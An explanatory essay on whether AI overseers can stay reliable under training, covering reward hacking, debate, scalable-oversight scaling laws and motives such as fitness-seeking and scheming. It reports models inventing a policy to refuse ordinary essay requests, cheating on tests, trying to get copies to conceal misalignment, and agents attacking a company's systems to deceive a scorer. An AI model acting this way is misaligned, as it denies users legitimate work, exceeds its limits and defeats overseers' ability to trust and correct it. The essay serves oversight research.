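An agent that wants high ratings would have to earn them with good work if nothing it wrote could fool its overseer. In the comments on William_S's 2019 post, Wei Dai asked William Saunders whether an overseer could remain reliable throughout a long training run. If the amplified overseer has any weakness, training should eventually sample an answer that exploits it and gets a high rating without being good. Repeated updates would then make that answer the model's usual one, as they did with the persuasive false answer in the earlier three-answer example.

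Saunders agreed, and thought imitation had the same problem. He believed the plan was to make the overseer robust, but said someone still had to work out how and demonstrate it. He had two hopes, which he described as IOUs. The overseer might spend more effort on each new answer, so that training could keep sampling without her ever accepting a bad one. Or she might avoid accepting bad answers by also rejecting many that were probably good.

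### The cost of careful checking

The invented numbers from the earlier example of a wide search also help with the first hope. If each answer independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of fooling the drug reviewer, the chance that at least one of n answers fools her is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n

This is 0.1% for 10 answers and, as before, 63% for 10,000. Now suppose she checks each answer more carefully than the one before, so that the k-th has a chance of only 0.0001/k². However many answers she rates, the total chance can't exceed

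0.0001 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = 0.0001 × π²/6

which is less than 0.017%.

How much effort the overseer needs depends on how quickly extra effort reduces her mistakes. If doubling her effort halves her error rate, the 100th answer takes 10,000 times as much effort to check as the first. If the first check took one minute, the 100th would take about a week of round-the-clock work. If every extra hour halves her error rate instead, the 100th answer takes only about 13 extra hours, and the 10,000th about 27.

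Saunders's hope also assumes that any deceptive answer will fail once the overseer has enough computing power. If one answer in a million would fool her however long she thought about it, a million answers would again give a 63% chance that at least one would fool her.

The second hope is justified only if strictness eliminates a larger share of deceptive answers than of good ones. Suppose the reviewer rejects every plan she doesn't fully understand, and this eliminates nine out of ten good plans. If it also eliminates nine out of ten deceptive plans, the plans she accepts are no more trustworthy than before. They could even be less trustworthy, because a deceptive plan may be easier to follow than a good plan for a difficult study.

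### Searching less

Wei Dai asked whether training could use quantilization instead of looking for the highest-rated answer. A quantilizer starts with a trusted source of answers, such as human experts, and picks at random from the best-rated share, q, of what that source would produce. If P₀(x) is the probability that the source gives answer x, the quantilizer gives it with probability

P(x) ≤ P₀(x) / q

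Suppose again that 1 in 10,000 of the source's answers would fool the reviewer. Even if she gives all of those answers her highest rating, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving one. In that case, an agent that takes the best of 10,000 answers has a 63% chance.

Repeated training can remove this protection. If designers treat each round's model as the trusted source for the next round, the factors multiply. With q at 10%, four rounds could make a deceptive answer 10,000 times as likely as it was originally, and the limit would no longer rule anything out. Designers could use the original source in every round, but the model could then choose only from answers that source might have given.

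Another option is to restrict the answers. Saunders suggested automatic checks that discard anything outside a predefined class. In a debate between AI systems, for example, each move might have to come from a fixed library of human-written text or be a single direct quotation. He also imagined a sceptical human who quickly discards whatever she doesn't understand, and a model of her that discards anything unlike its training examples. He hadn't worked this out in detail and thought it might fail in some obvious way. A library of standard designs could cover a routine drug trial but not a new kind of study.

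### When the agent knows the overseer

The calculations above treat a successful deception as luck, but an agent with a good model of the reviewer doesn't have to pick answers at random. If it knows that she will spend a week on the 100th plan and still not ask who left the trial, the extra time doesn't reduce its chances of deceiving her. The answers aren't independent either, since an omission that gets past her once will probably get past her again.

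The agent's knowledge therefore has to be compared with that of the overseer's helpers. Christiano debated this in writing with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, in December 2022. Alfour imagined an AI supervisor that helps humans judge an agent's plans for up to a day ahead. The agent learns to avoid bad plans of that length. It then becomes able to plan years ahead and recommends a harmful plan, which the humans and the AI supervisor approve.

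Christiano asked how the planner had gained this ability and why the supervisor hadn't. In his version, the two are parts of the same network and learn from the same data. Training rewards the planner for plans that assisted humans rate highly, and the supervisor for answers that assisted humans judge accurate. Alfour suggested that the planner might search the internet for learning techniques and try ten before finding one that worked. Christiano replied that the supervisor could use the same technique to understand the planner's proposals.

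This is a good reply on behalf of approval-based amplification, where the reviewer's helpers are copies of the model she rates. If the model understands the missing patients well enough to exploit them, so do its copies, but they still have to tell her. Christiano said his own work focused on cases where the planner implicitly understands something that the supervisor doesn't use in its answers. He noted that training could always make the supervisor report the planner's beliefs, and would settle on something else only if it scored better. A convincing falsehood might score better when a human judges accuracy.

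Alfour also worried that the planner might come to rely on outside tools, or build a successor, until less and less of the important thinking happened inside the system people had checked. Christiano thought this was mostly the same problem repeated for the next system. An aligned planner would have to align its successor, just as people have to align the planner, and the humans rating its decisions would take that into account.

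They also disagreed about what experiments could show. Christiano was confident that researchers could study reward hacking in the laboratory beforehand and measure whether their remedies worked. Alfour doubted that good behaviour there would carry over to systems acting in the world. Researchers have now run many such experiments, although most use a language model as the rater.

### What training does to an unassisted rater

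The usual design has one judge that supplies the reward and a better one, often called the gold judge, that only measures progress. In a 2023 paper, Leo Gao and colleagues found that a model's score from the training judge kept rising while its score from the gold judge eventually fell. They called this overoptimization.

People can be misled too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models by a standard method of reinforcement learning from human feedback, then gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. Training made the models better at convincing these people, but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems. Training therefore widened the gap between how persuasive the models were and how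 well a hurried reader could check them. The researchers called for more work on helping human evaluators.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether more careful thinking by the rater is enough. They compared judges that score an answer immediately with judges that reason first. They trained both kinds to agree with a gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, and then used them to train smaller models for up to 1,200 steps.

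Every model trained by an immediate judge ended up reward hacking. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed it. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model didn't prevent it, which is discouraging for designers who hope to limit the search by keeping a model close to where it started. (The penalty is looser than the strict limit that a quantilizer enforces.)

Models trained by reasoning judges also got high scores from the gold judge, but their answers suggested that the judges' extra thinking hadn't worked. When asked for an essay about habits that lead to success, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters refused and claimed that a platform policy prohibited writing essays. It then added a line to make the answer look finished, praised its own refusal, and invented a policy that banned the exact request. The researchers inspected more than 100 of its answers and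 found that it used this strategy consistently.

The strategy still worked on the gold judge after the researchers rewrote the instructions to warn against such tricks. It also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a separate public benchmark, which rated the Llama model's creative writing above Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. The Llama model was less capable overall than the judges it fooled, but it had found a weakness in them over many rounds of training. Models trained from two other starting points scored lower on the benchmark, so success may depend partly on the habits a model begins with.

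These results complicate Saunders's first hope. More reasoning did improve the training judge, whose agreement with the gold judge rose from about 80 to 89 (100 is perfect) as its average reasoning grew from 43 to 982 tokens. Judges that reasoned less led to worse hacking, as measured by the gold judge. But the judge that reasoned most still rewarded the fake refusals. The experiment didn't test Saunders's proposal to increase the judge's effort with each new answer.

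Tests on ordinary answers also gave little indication of whether a judge could be exploited. After training, a 14-billion-parameter immediate judge agreed with the gold judge slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 versus 85.9), but only the immediate judge produced the familiar fall in gold scores. A reviewer who rates ordinary study plans accurately might therefore still be easy to exploit once a model has been trained on her ratings.

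### Breaking the judgement into pieces

Amplification relies on splitting up a judgement, and rubrics are a simple way to do that. A grader checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models checked the results. The trained model was small, so neither grader was obviously weaker than the model it rated.

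At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria for which the model had just started to earn credit and measured the share of that credit that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Larger rated models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak grader in much the same way.

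Most mistakes were mundane. For example, a criterion might require a plan to include how many patients left a trial and why, and the grader would give credit for the number alone. Other mistakes came from treating an implied point as stated, or from accepting a related point instead of the right one. The stronger grader made the same kinds of mistakes about a seventh as often.

Better grading didn't fix what the rubrics left out. In the medical run with the stronger grader, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could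 go wrong. A human reviewer who chooses her own questions can notice a problem that no rubric mentions, but only if she thinks to ask about it.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found a similar pattern with a fixed rubric. The gap between the training judge's score and a stronger judge's score grew from 29% to as much as 44% on one difficult set of medical questions. On a set of research questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak while the training score kept improving. A training judge that was too generous by a constant amount wouldn't explain this, because the two scores would still rise and fall together.

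Developers may be able to catch some of this without a perfect grader. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much a model's usual answers differed from those it gave when it could see the rubric. This measure closely tracked the panel's scores and stopped improving at about the same time they did. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, describes an auditing agent that flagged all six hacked training runs in one experiment. The drug reviewer could use these methods to decide when to stop training, but not which plans to trust.

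### Can a helper make up the difference?

In debate, one AI system argues for an answer while another looks for faults, and a judge decides. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested whether this improves the ratings themselves, without training any model on them. In five pairings, a stronger model solved a problem and a weaker one judged the solution. The study compared debate with letting the stronger model argue for its answer unopposed. The last column shows the change in the judge's accuracy score, which weights recognising right and wrong answers equally.

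| Task | Stronger model and judge | Problems each solves alone | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 points |

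The two small changes were within the range of chance. In the Gemini pair, the critic helped despite a large gap in problem-solving. Critics helped when they were better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and when the judge checked their claims. In the pairings that didn't improve, the judges treated the critic's objection as one more opinion and did less checking after receiving it. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings.

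Where debate worked, it mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong answers, by 7.3 to 10 points. This is the more useful kind of improvement for training, because accepting a bad answer teaches the model to repeat it. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit. A copy that points out the missing patients helps the drug reviewer if she then checks the trial records herself.

The results for human judges vary. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found it difficult to give people useful help when they could already see the output of an AI system they knew was usually right. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19 with judges who were biased about the subject. Human judges reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 78.5% for language models playing people with similar backgrounds and beliefs. But simulated people may be a poor guide to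 real ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found a difference in the opposite direction, with debate helping humans but not weaker models. It also reviews earlier experiments, including some in which short debates didn't help readers and others in which debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text the judge hadn't seen.

None of this shows whether a helper's advantage lasts once a model trains against the assisted judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested that directly at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). Rohin Shah, who argued with Turner about graders, co-wrote the paper. The team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems with a smaller model, Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems. The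 trained model started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge.

In the debate version, the same model played both the solver and the critic. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six favoured the solver, the solver earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The model improved at both roles during training, but the judge never changed. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

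| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on correct answers. With the judge alone, rewards kept rising after accuracy peaked and began to fall, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge remained reliable for much longer. This stability may matter more than the two-point increase in peak accuracy, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

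A weaker judge led to faster hacking, but letting the solver answer the critic compensated for this. Debate also did better than the judge alone when the researchers told the model to behave badly at the start.

Of these experiments, this one is the closest to approval-based amplification, because the helper is the model being rated and improves along with it. But in early trials without a word limit, the helper's critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they think that without such restrictions critics will probably hack the judge by default. The limit also stops an honest critic from explaining a complicated fault. In similar experiments by Wells and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with false objections.

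The drug reviewer's helpers could exploit her too if training rewards them for persuading her. MONA wouldn't prevent this, since a false objection can earn its reward in a single step. The critic's job is also easier in mathematics than in drug research, because whether a proof step is wrong doesn't depend on who reads it. Experts may disagree about whether a missing group of patients would have changed a trial's result.

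### A widening gap

A few points of accuracy on mathematics problems are a small gap compared with the one between people and a much more capable system. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how oversight changes as the gap grows. They gave language models separate Elo ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight. Elo is the system used in chess, where the chance that an overseer rated E_G beats an opponent rated E_H is

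p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

They then related these ratings to each model's general ability, as measured by its rating on a public leaderboard. In one game, players had to identify a hidden enemy in a group. In others, an overseer judged a debate, looked for a hidden flaw in a program, or tried to stop a fictional AI system from escaping its company.

Against an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability, oversight had an estimated success rate of 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in the hidden-enemy game, 10.0% for flawed programs and 9.4% for the escape. A debate judge who flipped a coin would be right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than chance. Encouragingly, more capable judges performed better in debate, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them.

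These estimates already allow for oversight in several steps, in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Approval-based amplification has a similar structure, since each round's helpers come from the round before. Adding steps can help, but it can also hurt because every step has to succeed.

Suppose that overseers and opponents gain equally from general ability, and that a game favours the overseer by 400 points when the two are equally able. She then has a 50% chance of succeeding in one step against an opponent 400 points more able. If an intermediate system halfway between them splits the task into two steps, each step has a 76% chance of success, and both succeed 58% of the time. If the game gives her no advantage, her chance is 9% in one step and 6% in two. Dividing training into small rounds therefore helps the drug reviewer only if the task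 of rating study plans favours her enough. If a plan's author can hide a flaw more easily than an equally able reviewer can find it, extra rounds make her more likely to fail.

The researchers told the models to play these roles instead of training them to win, so an agent with thousands of rounds of practice might do better against its overseer than the estimates suggest. They also treated the steps as independent, although a helper can pass an earlier reviewer's mistakes on to the next step. An overseer could do well in these games and still have the kind of weakness that Turner's estimates of 95% and 90% are about.

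## Does training on ratings produce an agent that wants ratings?

Turner's objection concerns agents that want high ratings for their own sake, and training on ratings may not produce one. Turner himself doubts that it usually would. Writing as TurnTrout, he gave his reasons in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). The opposing argument is that wanting a high score helps in every training episode, whatever the task, so training should favour it. (An episode is a stretch of work that shares one reward, such as a single study plan.)

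### What a reward strengthens

Turner describes someone who goes for pizza with friends after work. The taste triggers reward in her brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "it'll be fun to see my friends" and "the pizza shop is nearby". None of these thoughts is about reward. If she had also been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the reward would have strengthened that thought too, and she would have become slightly more motivated by reward.

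Turner makes the same point about a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was just doing, such as recognising trash and picking it up. Later the robot might learn what the button does and consider pressing it. But a robot that cares about putting away trash can predict that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons, and that less trash would then get put away. Quintin Pope, who helped Turner develop the idea, adds that the robot might still take control of the button to stop people from changing its values. It would then have a reason to seek power even though it doesn't want reward.

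The argument applies to REINFORCE, so if the drug-study model was thinking about patients when it wrote a plan the reviewer liked, training makes it more likely to think about patients next time.

Turner expects intelligent agents to care about reward a little, but not as their main motive. He thinks most people, for example, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably rather get the reward without doing the task than do the task without getting the reward. A drug-study model would qualify if it would reliably rather get a rating of 1 without producing a plan than produce a sound plan without getting a rating, even if it had no explicit idea of reward.

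### The argument from selection

Training keeps whatever scores well. Wanting high scores gives a model a reason to do well at drug studies, programming and poetry, whereas caring about patients helps only with drug studies. One might conclude that training on many kinds of task will select for a model that wants high scores.

Turner replies that this argument proves too much and, like Christiano, cites evolution as a counterexample. Training also selects for anything that always accompanies reward. Suppose an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object. Training then favours an agent that wants red objects as much as it favours one that wants reward.

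He also rejects an appeal to mathematical proofs that some learning algorithms end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward. The proofs' conditions don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. If they did hold, people's own learning would force them to cross the world for any sufficiently pleasurable drug.

The writer Gwern disagrees. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, records his view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner allows some exceptions, such as AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximize reward. He suspects that the answer depends on how much of its computation an agent devotes to search while deciding what to do.

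His reply about red objects works when several motives earn the same reward, but a small difference can matter. Suppose the drug-study model starts each plan by thinking about either the patients or the rating. If both approaches lead to an average rating of 0.80, the updates favour neither on average. Now suppose that thinking about the rating leads to an average of 0.82, because the model occasionally exploits something the reviewer overlooks. Let p be the probability that it starts with the rating. With a learning rate of 1 and the same exact updates as in the earlier example of three answers, each update increases the logit for the rating, relative to the one for the patients, by

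2 × 0.02 × p(1 − p)

If p starts at 0.1, it reaches one half after about 330 updates. If it starts at one in a million, it takes about 25 million updates. These numbers illustrate why the starting point matters so much, although a real network doesn't choose between two separate motives. A model can be strongly rewarded for thinking about its score only if it sometimes does so.

In 2022, Turner was mostly thinking of robots that begin training with no idea of reward. He asked why a robot that puts away trash in a blue room should start out thinking about reward any more than about making the walls blue. But a language model is trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. In a later essay, Turner withdraws his argument that an agent would learn the idea too late for it to become a main goal.

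He now considers reward-seeking more likely for two further reasons. Models may have learned from their training data the stereotype that smart AI systems always chase reward, and may act it out. He also thinks developers could easily make a language model prioritize reward by telling it to. But he still predicts that reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer spontaneously.

### Motives that would earn high scores

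Alex Mallen, who studies the motives of AI systems, asks which patterns of thought would do most to make training preserve them. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, he describes three kinds of motive that could lead to the same high-scoring behaviour.

- A fitness-seeker wants to be selected by training, or wants something closely tied to selection, such as reward.
- A schemer has some other long-term goal and seeks reward so that it can survive training and pursue that goal later.
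- A kludge is a collection of narrower aims and habits that happen to score well together, such as flattering users and copying expected answers into programs.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly distinguishes models that want to do well in training for its own sake from those that want it as a means to another goal. Mallen builds on this distinction in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026). He thinks training might favour fitness-seekers because their one simple goal applies to every task, so updates from every task can strengthen it. A schemer must also reason that it should score well only as long as this serves its long-term goal. If that reasoning never affects what the model does in training, it may gradually disappear.

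Turner similarly wrote in 2022 that training on both mazes and sonnets might strengthen thoughts about reward more broadly than thoughts about either task. But a simple goal doesn't make the rest of the model simple. The drug-study model has to learn how many patients a trial needs whatever its goal is, so the goal of getting a high rating may leave it with almost as much to learn.

Mallen himself thinks it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise, and he doubts that they would all want the same thing. One might want a high score for the whole episode, while another might care only about the score credited to its current action. These two agents behave identically when each answer gets a single rating, as in the basic version of approval-based amplification, but they can behave differently when a project has several rated steps. MONA would favour the second agent, which might be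 safer because a single step gives it little opportunity to take over. However, MONA could also produce a kludge.

Another of his examples is a model that sees itself as a helpful assistant but has come to believe that users want whatever gets rewarded. It falls between readings (b) and (c), since it wants to please the reviewer but misjudges how. If the drug-study model were like this, it might stop leaving out the missing patients once someone convinced it that the reviewer would be upset about them, whereas a model that only wanted the 0.95 would have no reason to change.

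Under Anthropic's persona selection model, a language model is like an author who can write many characters, one of which is the assistant that people talk to. Rewarding the drug-study model for misleading plans might then make it play a character who misleads people. That character could have several motives, which need not include wanting high ratings.

### What a reward hack leaves open

Cheating to get a high score doesn't prove that a model wants the score. A programming model that copies the expected answers into its code might want the score, but it might also have learned a habit, believe that the user only wants the tests to pass, or be trying to avoid changes that would interfere with another goal. Under all of these explanations, the model writes the same program and earns the same reward.

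Turner thinks people have confused two meanings of "reward hacking". In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended solution that scores well, such as the copied answers. In reward optimization, a model tries to raise the reward for its own sake, perhaps by rewriting the program that calculates the reward or by searching for whatever input its particular grader scores highest. He believes researchers have so far seen almost only specification gaming.

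The distinction is harder to apply to the drug study. A plan that hides the missing patients is an unintended solution, but the model may also have found it by deliberately searching for what the reviewer scores highest. To tell whether it did, people would need to know why it wrote the plan.

Reading the model's reasoning provides only limited evidence of whether it wants ratings. Turner gives four explanations for why a model might write, "To get higher reward, I should do X."

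- It may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well.
- It may be imitating the way AI systems talk about reward in texts it has read.
- It may want reward as a means to something else.
- It may want reward for its own sake.

Carlsmith accepts that rewarding a model for lies or undetected cheating may give it bad motives, but he considers it an open question which flaws in training lead to which kinds of dangerous behaviour. A model that learns to cheat at its tasks won't necessarily try to take over the world when it gets the chance.

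### Tests that separate the motives

Researchers can tell these motives apart only in situations where the motives lead to different choices. The table shows what four drug-study models might do. The developers tell each model the truth about its situation, and each model believes them.

| Situation | Wants ratings | Follows learned habits | Uses ratings to reach another goal | Wants what the reviewer wants |
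|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer would give a flawed plan 0.95 and the sound plan that a hospital needs 0.80 | Flawed plan | Whatever resembles its past successes | Flawed plan, if this helps it survive training | Sound plan, with a warning |
| Nobody will rate the plan | Hard to predict | Much the same as in training | Pursues its other goal, if it can get away with it | Sound plan |
| It can give itself a 1 without writing a plan, but the developers will then withdraw it | Takes the 1 | Probably writes a plan | Writes a plan | Writes a plan |

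The first situation can reveal a model that puts its score above the user's needs, but three different kinds of model might fail it. The last situation better isolates a model that wants only its current rating. Mallen calls such experiments "honest tests". The developers offer the model full control over its own training in an isolated container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The model would know that the developers might decide not to use it if it did, but that wouldn't deter a model that cares only about the current episode.

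Such a test works only if the model trusts the developers. Otherwise it might suspect that they will interrupt it and train it to stop. Developers could build a reputation for honesty, but if they train a model against its choices in these tests, it may just learn not to believe the offer. Passing also proves little, because schemers would pass, and so would a kind of fitness-seeker that wants to be the model people use and will give up reward for that.

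It is harder to predict what the agent will do when nobody will rate its plan. Mallen distinguishes two kinds of fitness-seeker. One always acts as if it were in training, however strong the evidence that it isn't, so it would still write the plan it thinks a rater would like. The other acts on its remaining motives when it believes nobody will rate or modify it. Those motives might be kind or dangerous, so good behaviour under observation wouldn't reveal much about what it would do then.

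Developers could also compare the training ratings with those of a gold judge. A gap would show that the model had learned to exploit its usual rater, though not why.

Turner has said his prediction would be proved wrong if researchers published a case of a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning that met certain conditions. Across varied tasks, the model would have to choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward more than 70% of the time. It must not have been told to maximize reward or trained on examples of doing so. It would also have to try to influence the reward, which can include deceiving whatever assigns it. A second, stricter prediction is about whether the behaviour can arise in a model that has not learned it from writing about misbehaving AI systems.

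This standard fits the approval-based case fairly well, since deceiving the drug reviewer would count. But a model that chose the rating over the task 40% of the time would fall short of Turner's threshold and still be a serious problem for the reviewer.

### Evidence from training experiments

In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* experiment, researchers tried to lead Claude step by step towards changing its own reward function. Claude changed it in only 8 of 33,000 trials, about 0.02%. Turner cites this as support for his view that models don't care about reward for its own sake.

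The result is good evidence against a strong urge to tamper. It is weaker evidence about whether the agent wants ratings, because an agent can seek them without tampering. Turner acknowledges that researchers have no experimental data on reward optimization without tampering, partly because they can't reliably test why a model chose an action.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) examines how learning to reward hack affects the rest of a model's behaviour. When models began to hack during training, their scores on tests of misalignment rose clearly. Models that never learned to hack showed no such increase. The researchers also trained some models with inoculation prompts, which presented hacking as something an aligned model could do. These models learned to hack too, but their misalignment scores were about the same as those of models that had never hacked.

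This supports part of Turner's account. If reward alone determined what a model came to want, the prompt should have made little difference. But the tests measured misbehaviour in general, so they don't show whether any of the models wanted reward.

The researchers then tried to instil the same belief by training a model on invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this belief much more often than the original model, even in a debate or when someone tried to dissuade it. It also described its own hacks more favourably. But the paper's full title reports that this training did not protect against misalignment. A model's statements about cheating may therefore be a poor guide to what it learns from cheating.

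### A model that cheats on its tests

METR, which tests the abilities and risks of AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). It counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test or used a strategy the task prohibited. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests.

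METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
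| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of ability. Excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, so the model must have cheated in every attempt at them.

METR was testing a finished model, and the scores weren't training rewards. The cheating could be a habit carried over from training, or the model could want high scores and treat any test as though it were part of training. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, which fits a habit slightly better than a single fixed goal. But a model that wants high scores would also change its behaviour if the wording changed its view of what the scorer accepts.

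METR also observed the model reasoning extensively about the test environment. OpenAI reported incidents in which the model had tried to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Concealment could protect a model's current score, but it could also help the model avoid being changed later.

METR was somewhat reassured that it could see the bad behaviour so easily. It would worry more if future models cheated much less, because they might have learned to hide it. If developers train against the cheating they can detect, they may remove the visible evidence of a rating motive without removing the motive.

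### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026, during an OpenAI evaluation of hacking skills, about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent's task was to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. Many agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) looked at what the agents were trying to achieve.

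The agents had already found a way to work out the flags and could have earned perfect scores by submitting them. But they had read a paper about the evaluation and believed that a scorer would check whether they had obtained the flags in the intended way. OpenAI wasn't using such a check. The agents spent days trying to satisfy or deceive this imagined scorer, much as Turner's evaluation-child tries to impress the mother in his head.

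The investigators used AI systems to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gain shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
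| Carry out work that another agent had assigned | 25 |
| Reset the program they were meant to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

When limited to one main motive per agent, the classifier labeled about 60% of agents as trying to understand the scorer and about 30% as trying to find solutions or other agents' records. METR didn't have time to check these labels in detail, and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The investigators also relied on the agents' written reasoning, which is open to all four of Turner's interpretations.

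Some agents put their own scores first. One planned an experiment that would have helped the others learn more about the scorer, but cancelled it minutes before submitting its work because the experiment might have spoiled its own result. Others sacrificed their own chances to help the group. One of these had plenty of computing budget left and worried about wasting it, but decided that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero". Agents also shared discoveries when doing so brought them no clear benefit, and METR didn't notice any of them trying to free-ride on the others' work.

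An agent that cared only about its own score would have little reason to do this unless it no longer expected to pass. An agent that did this might instead want every copy of the model to score well, or it might have learned a general habit of helping its peers. Group pressure seems to have mattered too. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task, but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

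Ethical concerns stopped the agents only occasionally. One agent refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences. So at least some of the agents' inclinations could outweigh a chance to learn more about the scorer.

### Goal, habit or means

The Hugging Face agents' behaviour is hard to explain as a fixed habit of copying answers. They made new plans over several days, divided up the work and changed approach when something failed. Mallen expects a kludge of narrow motives to do badly at strategies very different from those in its training, so this flexibility is some evidence of a more general concern with passing.

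But the agents may have valued passing only as a sign that they had completed the task OpenAI gave them. Many also had no honest way to succeed, so they never faced Turner's choice between doing the task without getting the reward and getting the reward without doing the task. A better experiment would give similar agents a solvable task and a scorer they know is broken, then test whether they still do the task when doing it can't raise their score.

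There is less evidence that the agents were serving a hidden long-term goal. When they discussed altering records of their work, the reasoning METR saw was always about deceiving the automatic scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to avoid detection by people, although its AI classifiers could have missed clearer cases. METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour.

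Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment of current models as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like fitness-seeking. That seems a fair reading of both METR reports. The models often act as though passing matters more than doing what the user wanted, but they also help each other, follow habits and occasionally refuse. Mallen warns that a model's motives may change further after deployment, as it reflects on its goals or influences other copies of itself. Not all of this can be predicted from selection during training.

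None of this evidence comes from approval-based amplification. Developers have trained systems like these largely with automatic scoring, such as checking whether a program passes its tests. A human reviewer has reasons for her ratings that a model can learn, which gives it more basis for coming to care about what she wants than hidden tests would. But a reviewer can also be easier to flatter or mislead than a program that checks a sum.

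Her helpers may therefore affect what motivates the model as well as how accurately she rates it. In the earlier example, training favored thinking about the rating because plans made that way averaged 0.82 instead of 0.80. If her helpers catch the tricks and those plans average 0.78, each update makes the model less likely to start by thinking about the rating. But if they start catching the tricks only after the model starts that way 90% of the time, training needs about 330 updates to bring that down to half.
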